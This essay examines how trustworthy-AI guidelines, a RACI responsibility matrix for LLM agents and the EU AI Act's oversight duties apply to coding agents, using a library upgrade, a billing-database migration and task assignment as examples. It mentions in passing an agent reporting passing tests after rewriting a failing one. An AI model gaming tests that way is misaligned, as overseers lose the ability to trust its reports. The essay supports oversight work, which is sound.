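# Trustworthy-AI guidelines as criteria for human oversight of AI agents in software development

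## What the guidelines ask for and what has to be decided

Trustworthy-AI guidelines are published principles that describe when an AI system deserves trust. The main European set is the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI, which the High-Level Expert Group on AI published in April 2019. The European Commission had set up this independent panel in June 2018. The group wanted people to keep their ability to decide for themselves, oversee AI systems, answer for what those systems do and limit the harm they might cause.

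The group wrote for AI systems of every kind. Programmers must now apply such principles daily because they hand work to coding agents. A coding agent is a system built on a large language model (LLM, a model trained on text that produces text and code) that plans and carries out software work using tools such as a terminal, a code repository or a cloud account. Whenever a team uses one, somebody decides who does the task, who must approve it and who answers for the result. This is an allocation decision, and teams often make it by leaving the default settings unchanged.

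### From work item to release

Work on software usually starts with a work item, a short description of a fault or a wanted feature in the team's tracking tool. The agent searches the repository, which holds the project's code and its history, for the relevant files. It drafts a plan, edits the files and runs the tests. If a test fails, the agent processes the error message, edits the files again and reruns the tests, sometimes many times. Once the tests pass, it opens a pull request, a set of proposed code changes that colleagues can review before anyone merges them into the shared code. After the merge, a series of scripts builds the software and releases it, often to a small share of users first.

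A person can oversee the agent at any of these points, or at none. Many teams rely on the pull request because programmers reviewed one another's work there long before agents existed. But pull requests only cover changes that pass through the repository. An agent with credentials for a cloud account can delete a server or alter a database with a single command, without opening a pull request for a colleague to review.

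Outsiders cannot easily establish how much code agents write. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic sells Claude and reported this figure itself, and the share at other firms may be very different. The figure also does not show how closely anyone checked the code.

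### Three tasks for one agent

Suppose a company that sells subscriptions gives a coding agent access to its repository, cloud account and tracking tool. Three tasks come up in the same week.

One task is a routine library upgrade. The company's software uses an open-source date library, and a new version has come out. The agent has to change the version number, adjust a few lines that call the library and run the tests.

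Another is a change to the structure of the live billing database. The company now sells abroad, so it wants to replace the single amount column in the invoice table with separate columns for amount and currency. The agent has to write a script that converts the existing records and removes the old column while customers continue to pay.

Finally, the head of the team wants the agent to assign new work items to team members by past performance, using the record of who closed which items and how quickly. This will not change any code or cause a crash.

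### The seven requirements

The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) lists the expert group's seven requirements: human agency and oversight; accountability; transparency; technical robustness and safety; privacy and data governance; societal and environmental well-being; and diversity, non-discrimination and fairness. These requirements are not law, but the EU's AI Act has since made human oversight a legal duty for high-risk systems (European Commission, *Article 14*). Four of the ideas in the list matter most for allocation decisions.

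Human agency is people's ability to make their own informed decisions about the work. The expert group wanted users to have the knowledge and tools to understand an AI system to a satisfactory degree and, where possible, to challenge it. In software work this takes skill as well as information. An engineer who can no longer explain how the billing tables fit together may still have the right to refuse the agent's script, but she has no good grounds for doing so.

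Human oversight is a person's ability to understand, check, correct or stop what an AI system does. The group described its purpose as helping to ensure that a system does not undermine human autonomy or cause other adverse effects.

Under technical robustness and safety, the group wanted developers to take a preventative approach to risk, so that systems behave reliably and as intended and cause little unintended harm. This requirement covers security, accuracy, reproducibility and a fallback plan. It is the closest to risk mitigation, which means measures that make harm less likely or smaller, such as restricted permissions, tests, backups and staged release. For example, a backup of the billing database limits the damage from a bad script even if nobody was watching when the agent ran it.

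The group says accountability requires mechanisms that ensure responsibility for AI systems and their outcomes, along with audits and accessible redress for people who suffer harm. For an allocation decision, it helps to use a stricter definition, under which an identified person or organisation must explain a result and bear its consequences. A company can have mechanisms such as logs and an ethics board without having identified who is accountable for the billing change.

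The importance of the other requirements varies more across the sample tasks. Fairness hardly matters for the library upgrade, but it matters a great deal for assigning work, where someone may have a slow record because they were given hard items last year. Privacy matters for the invoices. Requirements can also conflict. A complete log of the agent's commands and their output makes the billing change easier to trace, but it may copy customers' data into a file that more people can open.

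### What became of the question about task allocation

The expert group's 2019 guidelines end with an assessment list, a set of questions for organisations that build or use AI. One question comes very close to an allocation decision. In it, the group asks organisations that bring an AI system into a work process whether they have considered the allocation of tasks between the system and humans, to allow meaningful interaction and appropriate human oversight and control. An adjacent question is about safeguards against overconfidence in the system, or over-reliance on it, at work.

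Organisations tried out the list between June and December 2019. More than 350 stakeholders took part, according to the European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI) for self-assessment* (2020). The expert group also held fifty in-depth interviews with selected companies and published the revised list in July 2020.

The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI)* (2020) omits the question about task allocation. It keeps the question about over-reliance but applies it to end-users in general. It also moves questions about work from human agency to a part on societal well-being titled "Impact on Work and Skills". There the group asks whether the organisation informed and consulted workers and their representatives in advance, whether workers understand what the system can and cannot do, and whether the system could de-skill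 them. These are good questions, and some are more concrete than the old one, but a company could answer them all without deciding which tasks the system does and which a person does.

The loss is limited. The 2019 question did identify the allocation as something to decide, but an organisation could answer yes if someone had merely *considered* it. The group also never offered either list as a pass-or-fail test for companies. It presents the 2020 version as a self-assessment tool, invites organisations to pick the elements they need and add their own, and declines to guarantee that a system assessed with it meets the requirements.

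### Who can stop the agent, and who answers for it

The 2020 list also defines three forms of oversight. Human-in-the-loop means that a person can intervene in every decision cycle of the system. Human-on-the-loop means that a person can intervene during the system's design and monitor its operation. Human-in-command means that a person can oversee the system's activity as a whole, including its economic, social, legal and ethical effects, and decide whether, when and how to use it.

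For the billing database, an engineer in the loop would approve each command before the agent runs it. An engineer on the loop would follow the run on a screen and interrupt it if the error count rose. The head of engineering would be in command if she had decided to let the agent touch billing data. The High-Level Expert Group on AI lets organisations select more than one of these forms. It also concedes that intervention in every decision cycle is in many cases "neither possible nor desirable". This applies strongly to software development, where an agent may run hundreds of commands for one work item. The group adds that, other things being equal, the less oversight a human can exercise, the more testing and the stricter governance a system needs. A team can therefore replace some oversight with testing, but the group does not specify how much testing makes up for a given reduction in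 oversight.

One person can easily have oversight of an agent while another is accountable for what it does. For example, a contractor on the night shift may watch the agent's runs and have permission to halt them. If a run destroys invoices, the customers, the auditors and the board will turn to the head of engineering. She must explain the loss and bear its consequences, although she was asleep during the run and could neither see nor stop it. The contractor may only have to provide a short written statement.

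The reverse arrangement is probably more worrying because it is easy to set up. A company puts a junior reviewer's name on every change so that somebody is answerable, but there are too many changes for the reviewer to understand. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, cautions that adding a person to a decision process does not in itself produce better outcomes, and that organisations should not use that person to deflect accountability for the system's decisions.

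*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) treats risk mitigation as the main objective of oversight. It concludes that an overseer needs sufficient causal power over the system and its effects, suitable access to knowledge about them, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. For a reviewer of pull requests, causal power means permission to block the merge, which a company can grant quickly. The other conditions take staffing and time. Access to knowledge means a readable account of what the agent changed and why. Self-control suffers at the end of a long day of reviews, and the reviewer's intentions do not fit the role if their bonus depends on how fast changes go out.

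Even a well-placed overseer is subject to automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output without enough checking. A reviewer who has seen the agent's last fifty library upgrades work will read the next one less closely. That is sensible up to a point, since checking takes time and the agent has a record. But it is a problem if she reads the billing script just as loosely, because successful upgrades are weak evidence that the script is correct.

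### How far to automate

Engineers faced the allocation problem in cockpits and control rooms long before LLMs. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), who study human factors (how people work with machines), proposed a model for deciding which functions of a system to automate and to what extent. They first divide the work into four functions that a machine can take over: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying it out.

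The division fits coding agents well. In the billing task, the agent acquires information when it retrieves the table definitions and a sample of invoices. It analyses that information when it works out which parts of the software use the old column. It selects an action when it chooses, for example, to convert the records in place instead of building a new table beside the old one. It carries out the action when it runs the script. Asking whether the agent should do the database change is therefore too coarse. A team can let the agent do all the reading and analysis, have it propose two plans, leave the choice to an engineer, and forbid it to run anything on live data.

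Each function can also be automated to a different degree. For decisions and actions, Parasuraman and colleagues used a scale of ten levels. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if a person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts. At level 7 it acts and then informs the person. At level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person. Levels 5 and 6 differ in what happens when nobody responds. Level 5 is an approval gate, a point at which work stops until a named person approves it. At level 6 the computer acts when the time runs out, so the billing script would run even if the engineer was away.

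Parasuraman and colleagues choose among the levels by first considering the effects on human performance: mental workload, situation awareness, complacency and loss of skill. Secondary criteria include the automation's reliability and the severity of the consequences when a decision or action is wrong. A designer picks a provisional level for each function, examines its effects on the people involved, adjusts it, and then repeats the process with the secondary criteria. Under this model, a highly reliable coding agent may still be the wrong choice if the team that must step in when something goes wrong has forgotten how the system works, though most arguments about coding agents begin with reliability.

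Official design rules also reflect this thinking. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's human-factors standard, includes a table of automation levels. The regulator also expects an automated system to keep its user informed of its mode, intent, function, output and any failure. But aviation designers largely settle what a machine does before delivery, whereas a coding agent chooses its own steps as it runs and can go from reading a log to deleting a file within seconds. A level of automation set only by instructing the agent is weaker than one that the agent's permissions enforce.

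"Cost of consequences" tends to blur two further properties of a task that are worth separating for software: reversibility and ease of verification. Reversibility is how much of the effect someone can undo, how fast, and with what loss. Ease of verification is how little effort someone who didn't do the task needs to tell whether the result is right.

| Task | Reversibility | Ease of verification |
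|---|---|---|
| Library upgrade | High: restore the old version within minutes | High: tests and release notes catch most faults |
| Billing database | Low once the old column is gone: restoring a backup loses every invoice written since | Medium: a trial on a copy helps, but rare old records may convert wrongly and surface at month's end |
| Assigning work items | High for one item, low for a year of them: a colleague who never received the hard items did not learn from them | Low: nobody sees how a different assignment would have gone |

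The ratings are rough, and a careful engineer would dispute some of them. Installing a library, for example, can run code from its publisher, so a tampered release may steal credentials before a reviewer has opened the pull request, and restoring the old version does not undo the theft. Still, the two properties help decide where to place a check. A step that is hard to undo has to be checked beforehand, but if the result is easy to undo and verify, a check afterwards may be enough. Where verification is hard, as with assigning work, an approval gate accomplishes less than it appears to, because the approver has little to compare the proposal with. Giving the people who receive the assignments a right to object might achieve more.

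### Trying to settle one decision with a principle

Suppose the only guidance for an allocation decision is the phrase "ensure human oversight". The agent has finished the script that splits the amount column, and the decision is whether the agent may run it on the live billing database on Tuesday afternoon.

One company has an engineer approve every command. In a second, a colleague approves the pull request and the script runs unattended the next day. A third has an engineer on call who watches the error rate and can stop the script. In a fourth, management decided in January that agents may maintain databases, and nobody looks at this run. All four can say in good faith that they have human oversight, and each can point to a form of it that the expert group recognises. Yet they are exposed to very different losses. In the third company, for example, if the script removes the old column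 in its first seconds, the engineer will see the errors too late to prevent the removal.

The assessment questions do not distinguish these companies much better. In its 2020 list, the High-Level Expert Group on AI asks about training in oversight, mechanisms to detect and respond to adverse effects, and a stop button or a procedure to abort safely. The company with the engineer on call can answer yes on training and detection, and probably on the stop button too. The sample checklist items in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) are more specific about the overseer, and include whether that person knows that people tend to overtrust AI outputs. These items cover whether an overseer is equipped for the job, but not whether the script may run on Tuesday.

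To settle it, the company needs an oversight criterion, meaning a rule that specifies what triggers it, who must act and what may not proceed until they do. For example, before any script deletes or rewrites records in the live billing database, the engineer who owns that database must run the script on a copy made the same day and approve the result. Until then, the agent has read-only credentials. Under this rule, the answer for Tuesday is no unless the engineer has done both. The rule rightly doesn't cover the library upgrade. It also doesn't cover the assignment of work items, which needs its own rule.

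The general wording is defensible because the expert group could not have foreseen agents that operate a cloud account. A list of triggers from 2019 would have missed them, while the principle still applies. Definite rules also have drawbacks. Every approval gate adds a request to somebody's queue, and people who approve forty requests a day approve them faster than people who approve two. A definite rule can also be badly chosen or go unread. So a criterion has to be judged by whether people follow it and whether fewer invoices go missing when they do, as well as by its wording.

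## A responsibility matrix for people and agents

Project managers have long used a table called a RACI matrix to agree on who does what. They list the tasks down the side and the people along the top, then mark each cell R for Responsible, A for Accountable, C for Consulted or I for Informed. For a monthly invoice run, for example, the bookkeeper might be responsible, the finance director accountable, the sales manager consulted and the support desk informed.

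*Facilitating Trustworthy Human-Agent Collaboration in LLM-based Multi-Agent System oriented Software Engineering* (Ronanki, 2025) gives LLM agents their own columns in this table. Krishna Ronanki, a doctoral student at Chalmers University of Technology and the University of Gothenburg, describes the five-page paper as work in progress. The paper covers systems in which several specialised agents share the work, and he considers dividing tasks between these systems and people one of the most pressing problems in using them. He uses the expert group's seven requirements as his reference for a trustworthy division, so the framework tries to derive allocation decisions directly from the guidelines.

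### What the four letters mean

Ronanki adapts the standard definitions so that an actor can be a person or an agent. A Responsible actor does the work. An Accountable actor delegates the task and must validate the outcome before anyone marks the task complete. A Consulted actor provides input. People decide for themselves how to use that input, but a Responsible agent should take it into account. An Informed actor hears about the task's progress but doesn't have to do anything.

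Under this definition, the Accountable person mainly checks the work. An engineer who validates the billing script has met her responsibility once she marks the task complete. Ronanki doesn't say whether she must also explain the loss if invoices are found missing a month later. Many companies would expect her to, but they would have to write that requirement down separately.

### Nine steps and three constraints

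A team starts by listing the tasks in the process (step 1). Ronanki wants every task to be artefact-based, meaning that it produces something a person or a program can inspect, such as a document or code. The team then lists the people and agents it needs (step 2) and the regulatory and compliance constraints that apply to them (step 3). It decides which tasks agents can automate (step 4) and makes sure that the chosen agents are technically proficient at them (step 5). Then it fills in the letters (step 6), compares them with the constraints from step 3 and reassigns roles if there is a conflict (step 7). It designs workflows for the automated tasks (step 8) and checks those against the same constraints (step 9).

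None of these steps includes the expert group's seven requirements. Both checks concern regulation, for which Ronanki uses the EU AI Act. A team can therefore complete all nine steps without asking whether an assignment is fair, unless a law or company rule requires it to.

Three constraints apply to the letters themselves:

1. Every task has at least one Responsible actor.
2. Every task has at least one Accountable actor. The only exception is a task whose output the agents do not influence, because they are merely Informed or have no role.
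3. No agent may be Responsible unless at least one human is Accountable.

Ronanki's rule that a human must be Accountable for an agent's work is the most useful part of the framework. It is easy to remember, and it excludes arrangements that might tempt teams, such as having one agent write code and another review it. However good the reviewing agent is, this is not enough, because no human is responsible for validating the result. The rule is also easy to audit, since a manager can check the table for rows with an R in an agent's column and no A in a human's.

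However, the rule applies only when an agent does the work. If a person writes the billing script, none of the three constraints prevents the team from making an agent the sole Accountable actor, and the definition of Consulted even allows for a non-human Accountable actor. Ronanki probably did not intend this, since a human holds every A in his example. The wording "at least one" also lets two people share an A, and each may then assume the other has checked the script.

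### The planning phase as an example

Ronanki demonstrates the framework on the planning phase of DevOps, an approach that combines software development and operation. The phase has six tasks and involves three people. The product owner decides what the product should offer and in what order. The business analyst finds out what customers need. The scrum master looks after the team's use of Scrum, a method that divides work into short periods called sprints.

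Ronanki adds three agents. Agent A imitates a product owner, and agent B imitates a requirements engineer, who works out and writes down what the software must do. He modelled both on agents that other researchers had built for an experiment on user stories, which are short descriptions of a feature from the user's point of view. Agent C is a Scrum assistant that, to the best of his knowledge, does not exist.

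The following table sorts his assignments by letter instead of giving each actor a column:

| Task | Responsible | Accountable | Consulted | Informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements elicitation | Business analyst | Product owner | Agents B and C | Scrum master, agent A |
| Product roadmap | Product owner | Nobody | Agents A and C | Business analyst, scrum master |
| Features and user stories | Agent B | Business analyst | Agent A | Product owner, scrum master |
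| Product backlog (ordered list of pending work) | Agent A | Product owner | Business analyst (or only Informed) | Scrum master |
| Sprint planning | Agent C (hypothetical) | Scrum master | Agent A | Product owner |
| Task allocation | Agent C (hypothetical) | Scrum master | Agent A | Product owner |

People do the work in the top two rows. Ronanki argues that requirements elicitation, which means finding out from customers what they need, should stay with people because the requirements should come from the customer. An agent could write a plausible list without asking anyone. He argues that people should also create the product roadmap, the long-term plan for the product, because several parties have to work it out together so that they agree on the vision, learn to collaborate and manage risk. If an agent wrote the roadmap, those parties would be no closer to agreement. These are arguments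 about human agency, though he doesn't use the term here, and they would hold even if the agent's text were flawless.

He considers the other four tasks suitable for automation. His argument for automating sprint planning and task allocation is weaker: he says they are artefact-based. A roadmap is an artefact too, and a team that plans a sprint also has to agree on what it can manage. If discussion is a reason to leave the roadmap to people, it is also a reason to leave them at least part of sprint planning.

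Ronanki's check on the agents' proficiency is also weak. He infers that agents A and B can do their tasks from the roles he modelled them on, and that agent C can do its tasks because somebody would have fine-tuned it for Scrum. Neither inference involves a test, although agent C has a role in four of the six rows and does the work in two. *Large Language Models for Requirements Engineering* (2026) suggests why a test would matter. It found that LLMs were generally reliable at well-defined decisions such as classifying users' requests, but more prone to unsupported or incomplete output when they had to generate requirements documents or combine information from several sources. Agents A and B have to do this kind of generation in Ronanki's example, and the matrix has no way to record that their output needs closer review than a classification would.

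### Where the example breaks its own rules

The roadmap row marks no one as Accountable. Ronanki explains that his second constraint permits this and that the product owner, who is Responsible, is also Accountable. But the exception in that constraint covers only agents that are Informed or have no role, and agents A and C are both Consulted on the roadmap, so his own rule requires the row to mark someone as Accountable.

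Giving the product owner the A as well as the R would easily repair the matrix on paper, but then the person who writes the roadmap also validates it, and nobody else checks what she took from the agents. How much this matters depends on how strongly a Consulted agent influences the result. *Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering* (2026) gives some reason for concern, because it found that LLM support had a negative effect on requirements inspection, in which people read requirements to find defects. It cautions that LLMs may make inspectors, especially novices, engage less with the requirements and detect fewer defects, and it suggests keeping LLMs for later phases, such as a review after the inspection. Writing a roadmap is a different task, so the result may not carry over. Still, the LLM in that study was only supporting people who did the inspection themselves, which is roughly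 what Ronanki calls Consulted. He was right to limit the exception to agents that have no influence on the output.

The legal checks have a similar problem. In step 7, Ronanki finds no conflict with the AI Act because a human is Accountable wherever an agent is Responsible or Informed. This leaves out Consulted agents, and the roadmap row has two of them and no one Accountable. In step 8, he suggests that the business analyst use agents B and C to draft a questionnaire or plan meetings with customers, and that the product owner get help from agents A and C with the roadmap. He then contradicts this in step 9 by concluding that the Act's requirements do not apply to these two tasks because their workflows do not involve LLMs.

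These are probably slips in a short paper, and they don't affect the rule about Accountable humans. But if a company copied the example, its records would show no LLM use in elicitation or the roadmap even though its staff used agents for both, and an auditor who relied on the records would have no reason to check either.

### The three sample tasks in the matrix

The library upgrade fits the framework well. The coding agent is Responsible, the engineer who maintains the service is Accountable, and whoever is on call that night is Informed. The artefact is the pull request, which the engineer validates by reading the changes and the test results. If anything, the framework is too strict here, because it requires an Accountable human for every upgrade, however easy the upgrade is to verify and undo. A company with hundreds of small upgrades a month would spend a lot of scarce reviewing time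 on them, unless it interprets "responsible for the validation" loosely enough to let the engineer rely on the tests.

For the billing database, the letters are nearly the same. The agent is Responsible, the engineer who owns the database is Accountable, an accountant is Consulted and the support desk is Informed. But the billing change is much harder to undo, and Ronanki has no letter, step or constraint for reversibility. He also asks the Accountable actor to validate the outcome before the task counts as complete, which is too late here because the agent has already run the script and the old column is gone.

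A careful team can avoid this problem by splitting the task into writing the script and running it. Ronanki's step 8 contains a suitable pattern. In his planning example, the business analyst has to verify the user stories before an agent generates the backlog from them. A similar approval gate could require the engineer to verify the script and a trial on a copy before anyone runs it on live data. But the team must already know that the run is the dangerous part, and the framework may obscure this. A team that lists only tasks with an artefact will list "write the conversion script" and may forget the run. A letter in a table also doesn't restrict the agent's credentials. If the agent can write to the live database, it can run the script before the engineer has read it.

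The largest omission in Ronanki's example is in the row for assigning work items. The hypothetical agent C allocates the items, the scrum master is Accountable, agent A is Consulted and the product owner is Informed, but the developers who will receive the items are not in the table. Ronanki asks for the actors required to complete the task, and an agent can complete a list of assignments without the developers. Yet their workload and reputation depend on that list, and they may know why a colleague's record looks slow. The expert group's 2020 list includes the question of whether an organisation informed and consulted its workers. The matrix already has letters for both, so the developers could be given a column with a C in this row. The EU AI Act may also treat this use of AI as high-risk. Even with the developers' input, the scrum master would have little to validate the assignments against.

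In all three cases, the table shows who is supposed to validate the result, but not whether that person is able to. The team has to make sure that its agents are proficient, but no step requires the same for the people. A junior reviewer assigned forty A's satisfies the constraints just as well as an expert assigned one. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* includes causal power and access to knowledge among its conditions for effective oversight. An A gives the reviewer some causal power, since she can refuse to mark the task complete, but it does not give her access to knowledge or time to read the script.

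Each A may also involve considerable work. *Software Project Management with LLM-Based Automation* (2026) is an exploratory case study in a large software organisation, where project managers described uneven effects on productivity and a greater need for review and validation. The researchers conclude that LLMs shift effort between generating, validating, evaluating and coordinating rather than uniformly reducing it, and that trustworthy adoption depends mainly on managers' judgement in everyday planning and risk management rather than on new formal practices. This is some evidence against the need for a matrix, but it consists of managers' own perceptions in one organisation. Someone with good judgement would still have to decide who validates the billing script, and a table is an easy way to tell the others.

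### Evidence and uptake

Ronanki states that the framework has not yet been validated empirically. He planned a study of several cases using a groupware walkthrough, a method for judging how well a shared tool supports a group by stepping through the group's tasks. Experts and potential users would supply the data. Such a study could show that teams misread the letters or that a step is missing, but finding out whether fewer faulty scripts reach the live database would require comparing teams that use the matrix with teams that do not.

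No later validation seems to have appeared. Chalmers University's list of Krishna Ronanki's publications contained none in May 2026, and neither did his own website in June. This is weak evidence, because the list also lacked a journal article he published in 2026.

That article is related to the framework but does not test it. In *Recommendations for efficient and responsible LLM adoption within industrial software development*, Ronanki, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues (2026) derived seven recommendations from a study of three organisations that use LLMs in software work. The recommendations cover topics including which tasks suit LLMs, whether the relevant stakeholders are satisfied with the output, what skills practitioners need and how to develop mechanisms for human oversight. The team then surveyed practitioners from various industries online and reported a high level of agreement that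 the recommendations are relevant. This agreement is encouraging, but people can find advice relevant without following it, and the survey did not measure whether their software improved.

Ronanki and colleagues report that users prefer LLMs as assistants, which is at odds with the matrix. In the planning example, agents are Responsible for four of the six tasks, and people mostly validate what the agents produce. Practitioners who want an assistant might prefer more rows like the roadmap, where a person does the work and agents are Consulted, but Ronanki's example handles those rows worst. The team also leaves mapping the recommendations to the principles of the AI Act for future research, so this work, too, has yet to link practice to regulation.

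Amalfitano, Metzger and colleagues (2025) take up the rule about Accountable humans in *A Research Roadmap for Augmenting Software Engineering Processes and Software Products*. They began with a 2025 workshop and then reviewed the literature, selecting Ronanki's paper as one of 27 publications on agents that act as teammates. They write that the rule ensures human control over critical activities. That claim is too strong, because the rule has not been tested empirically and a person with an A controls the outcome only if she has the time, knowledge and permissions to refuse it.

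Elsewhere in the same paper, Amalfitano and colleagues are more cautious, describing the accountability problem as "partially addressed" by frameworks with human oversight and unresolved for fully autonomous systems. Their open challenges include who is accountable when an agent introduces a defect through a change it made on its own, and how agents could detect and roll back their own harmful changes. They suggest formal accountability frameworks, perhaps with contract models or "permission scoping", which presumably means limiting what each agent may do. For the billing database, limiting permissions would help more than adding another letter to the matrix.

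### Trustworthiness as a property of the agent

Ronanki largely takes the agents as given and looks for a person to check them. In *Trustworthy AI Software Engineers*, Aleti, Hoda and colleagues (2026) ask what would make an agent trustworthy. They distinguish trust, a person's decision to rely on a system, from trustworthiness, the properties that justify this reliance. An engineer can therefore trust an agent that lacks those properties.

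Aleti and colleagues call an agent a software engineer only if it can handle work beyond coding, plan and use tools, collaborate with people, and respect human values while supporting accountability and oversight. They group the properties that make such an agent trustworthy under technical quality, transparency and accountability, ethical alignment, and "epistemic humility", meaning that the agent communicates its uncertainty and limitations. Ronanki's check on proficiency covers only part of technical quality. For example, an agent could write excellent conversion scripts but fail to mention that it had never seen invoices from before 2015.

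The two papers also treat accountability differently. Aleti and colleagues treat it partly as a property of the agent, whose actions and decisions somebody must be able to justify to different audiences. An agent can help by keeping records and giving reasons, but it cannot bear the consequences of a lost invoice. Even with a very trustworthy agent, the company still needs a person or organisation to bear them.

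Aleti and colleagues add most to the matrix on what the Accountable person should inspect. They argue that people cannot inspect everything agents produce, so they propose "evidence-centric inspection", in which developers examine selected evidence that the output is trustworthy. This might include how the output relates to the requirements, why the agent made its main decisions, and what it assumed. They also want code review to continue after release, with AI agents monitoring how the software behaves in production. Their vision paper has no data, so nobody knows yet whether reviewers would catch more faults this way.

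For the library upgrade, both proposals seem reasonable, because a fault found after release is easy to undo. For the billing database, monitoring would start too late. Selected evidence would help only if some of it came from a source other than the agent that wrote the script, since an agent that has overlooked the old invoices will probably leave them out of its summary. The engineer could instead run the script on a copy, and count the invoices and add up the amounts in each currency herself before and after the conversion. If the totals differ, she has grounds to refuse, even if the agent's explanation is convincing.

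## The EU AI Act's oversight duty and whether it reaches coding agents

Ronanki's matrix assigns a human to every agent but does not require that person to be competent. The EU AI Act does, but only for what it calls high-risk AI systems, which probably do not include most coding agents. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and the EU amended it in July 2026 through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Its oversight duties are still useful here because they specify what an overseer must be able to do.

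The Act divides the duties between providers and deployers. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the current wording of both definitions. A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority. In the sample company, the vendor of the coding agent is the provider and the company is the deployer.

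### Five abilities

Article 14 mainly concerns the provider, who must design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The provider can build oversight measures into the system or identify measures for the deployer to put in place. In the text the European Commission publishes, the article lists five abilities that the overseer should have "as appropriate and proportionate".

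An overseer should understand the system's capacities and limitations and be able to monitor it for anomalies. For the billing script, the engineer would need to know that the agent had looked at only a sample of invoices, and to notice if it opened a table the task did not require. She could hardly do this from a raw log of several hundred commands. A display that separated commands that read data from those that change it would help more.

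The overseer should also remain aware of automation bias, particularly when the system provides recommendations for people to decide on. A pull request is such a recommendation. This is the weakest of the five abilities, because a reviewer who knows about automation bias can still approve a library upgrade without reading it after approving many similar ones. A company could track how quickly its reviewers approve changes, but Article 14 does not require that.

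Interpreting a coding agent's output correctly takes more than being able to read code, because the agent also produces test results and a summary of its own work, and both can mislead. "All tests passed" means little if the agent rewrote a failing test, or if no test includes an invoice in yen, a currency without decimals.

The overseer should be able to decide not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. With the library upgrade, the engineer can close the pull request or restore the old version. She can reverse the change to the billing database only if somebody planned for it, for example by keeping the old column for a month. She can decide against using the agent only if someone on the team can still write the conversion script.

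Finally, the overseer should be able to intervene or stop the system so that it halts "in a safe state". A stop button alone does not achieve this, because if the engineer stops the billing script halfway, half the invoices may be in the new format and half in the old, and the billing software may fail on both. The script could instead group its changes into a transaction, which the database applies either completely or not at all. Some databases cannot undo changes to a table's structure this way, so the engineer might have to convert the records in small batches and remove the old column separately, much later.

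None of these abilities amounts to an approval gate. The engineer must be able to stop the agent, but the agent may carry on until she does. Article 14 requires an approval gate only for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for instance from camera images. The deployer may not act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it, although the Act allows exceptions in areas such as law enforcement and border control. The legislators could specify the trigger, who must act and which action has to wait because they knew exactly which decision worried them.

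### The people a deployer must assign

Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. A junior reviewer who does not understand database scripts lacks the competence to oversee them, and a contractor who must call a manager before halting a run lacks the authority. "Support" could well include enough time to read the changes, but the article does not define it, and deployers remain free to organise their own staff.

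Article 26 also requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and keep the logs under their control for at least six months in most cases. If they have reason to think that the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. Employers must inform workers' representatives and the affected workers before using a high-risk system at the workplace. The Act expressly allows national laws and collective agreements to give workers more protection.

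### Which of the three tasks is high-risk

The European Commission's *Article 6* page gives two ways for an AI system to be high-risk. The first covers certain regulated products that need an independent safety assessment, and safety components of those products. The second covers the uses listed in Annex III, including recruitment, credit scoring and border control. That list is exhaustive and does not include writing software, so Articles 14 and 26 do not apply to the library upgrade or the billing change.

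Assigning work items by past performance is different because point 4(b) of the annex, as artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces it, includes systems intended "to allocate tasks based on individual behaviour or personal traits or characteristics". It also includes systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour. In the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), performance includes the number of tasks completed and the speed of output, both of which the sample agent would use to assign work.

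The European Commission's *Employment* page gives an almost identical example, in which a law firm's system scores associates on billing hours, turnaround times and how promptly they answer emails, then uses the score to allocate clients' work. The Commission classifies the system as high-risk because it affects both the associates' current working conditions and their long-term careers. A developer who receives only small fixes could suffer in the same way.

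The company might hope for an exception. Under Article 6(3), a provider can exempt a system on the Annex III list if it meets one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into fixed categories.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it.
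- It prepares for an assessment without materially influencing the outcome.

None of these conditions exempts a system that profiles people. Profiling means processing personal data automatically to evaluate aspects of a person, such as performance at work. Ranking developers by how quickly they close items fits this definition.

The company cannot avoid the high-risk classification by having the head of the team approve every assignment. The European Commission explains that requiring human involvement does not make a system low-risk, because it does not change the system's purpose. Having one agent collect the closing times and another assign the items would not help either, because the Commission treats connected agents that together serve a high-risk purpose as one system.

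A different basis for the assignments would help. The Commission excludes systems that rely only on objective, external criteria such as availability or a required professional accreditation, so an agent that gave the next item to whoever was free would probably fall outside point 4(b).

Some common practices are harder to classify. Teams often assign a bug to the person who last changed the affected file. This uses a record of individual behaviour, but the purpose is to find someone who knows the code, not to reward speed. Code-review agents are also hard to classify because the Commission excludes tools that support workers by flagging possible mistakes only to them, whereas managers can usually read the comments on a pull request. A review agent is probably still outside the rule because its purpose is to check code, but that would be much less clear if the company set it up to count each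 developer's mistakes for the annual appraisal.

A company that uses a coding agent to assign work may also take on the provider's duties. Under Article 25, a deployer takes on these duties when it modifies a system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk. The company itself would then have to ensure that the system supports the five abilities. It is unclear whether instructing the agent is enough to modify its intended purpose. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on these responsibilities.

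If a vendor advertises its agent as suitable for practically anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of the agent's intended purpose. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes them. A vendor that presents its agent only as a programming tool is in a safer position.

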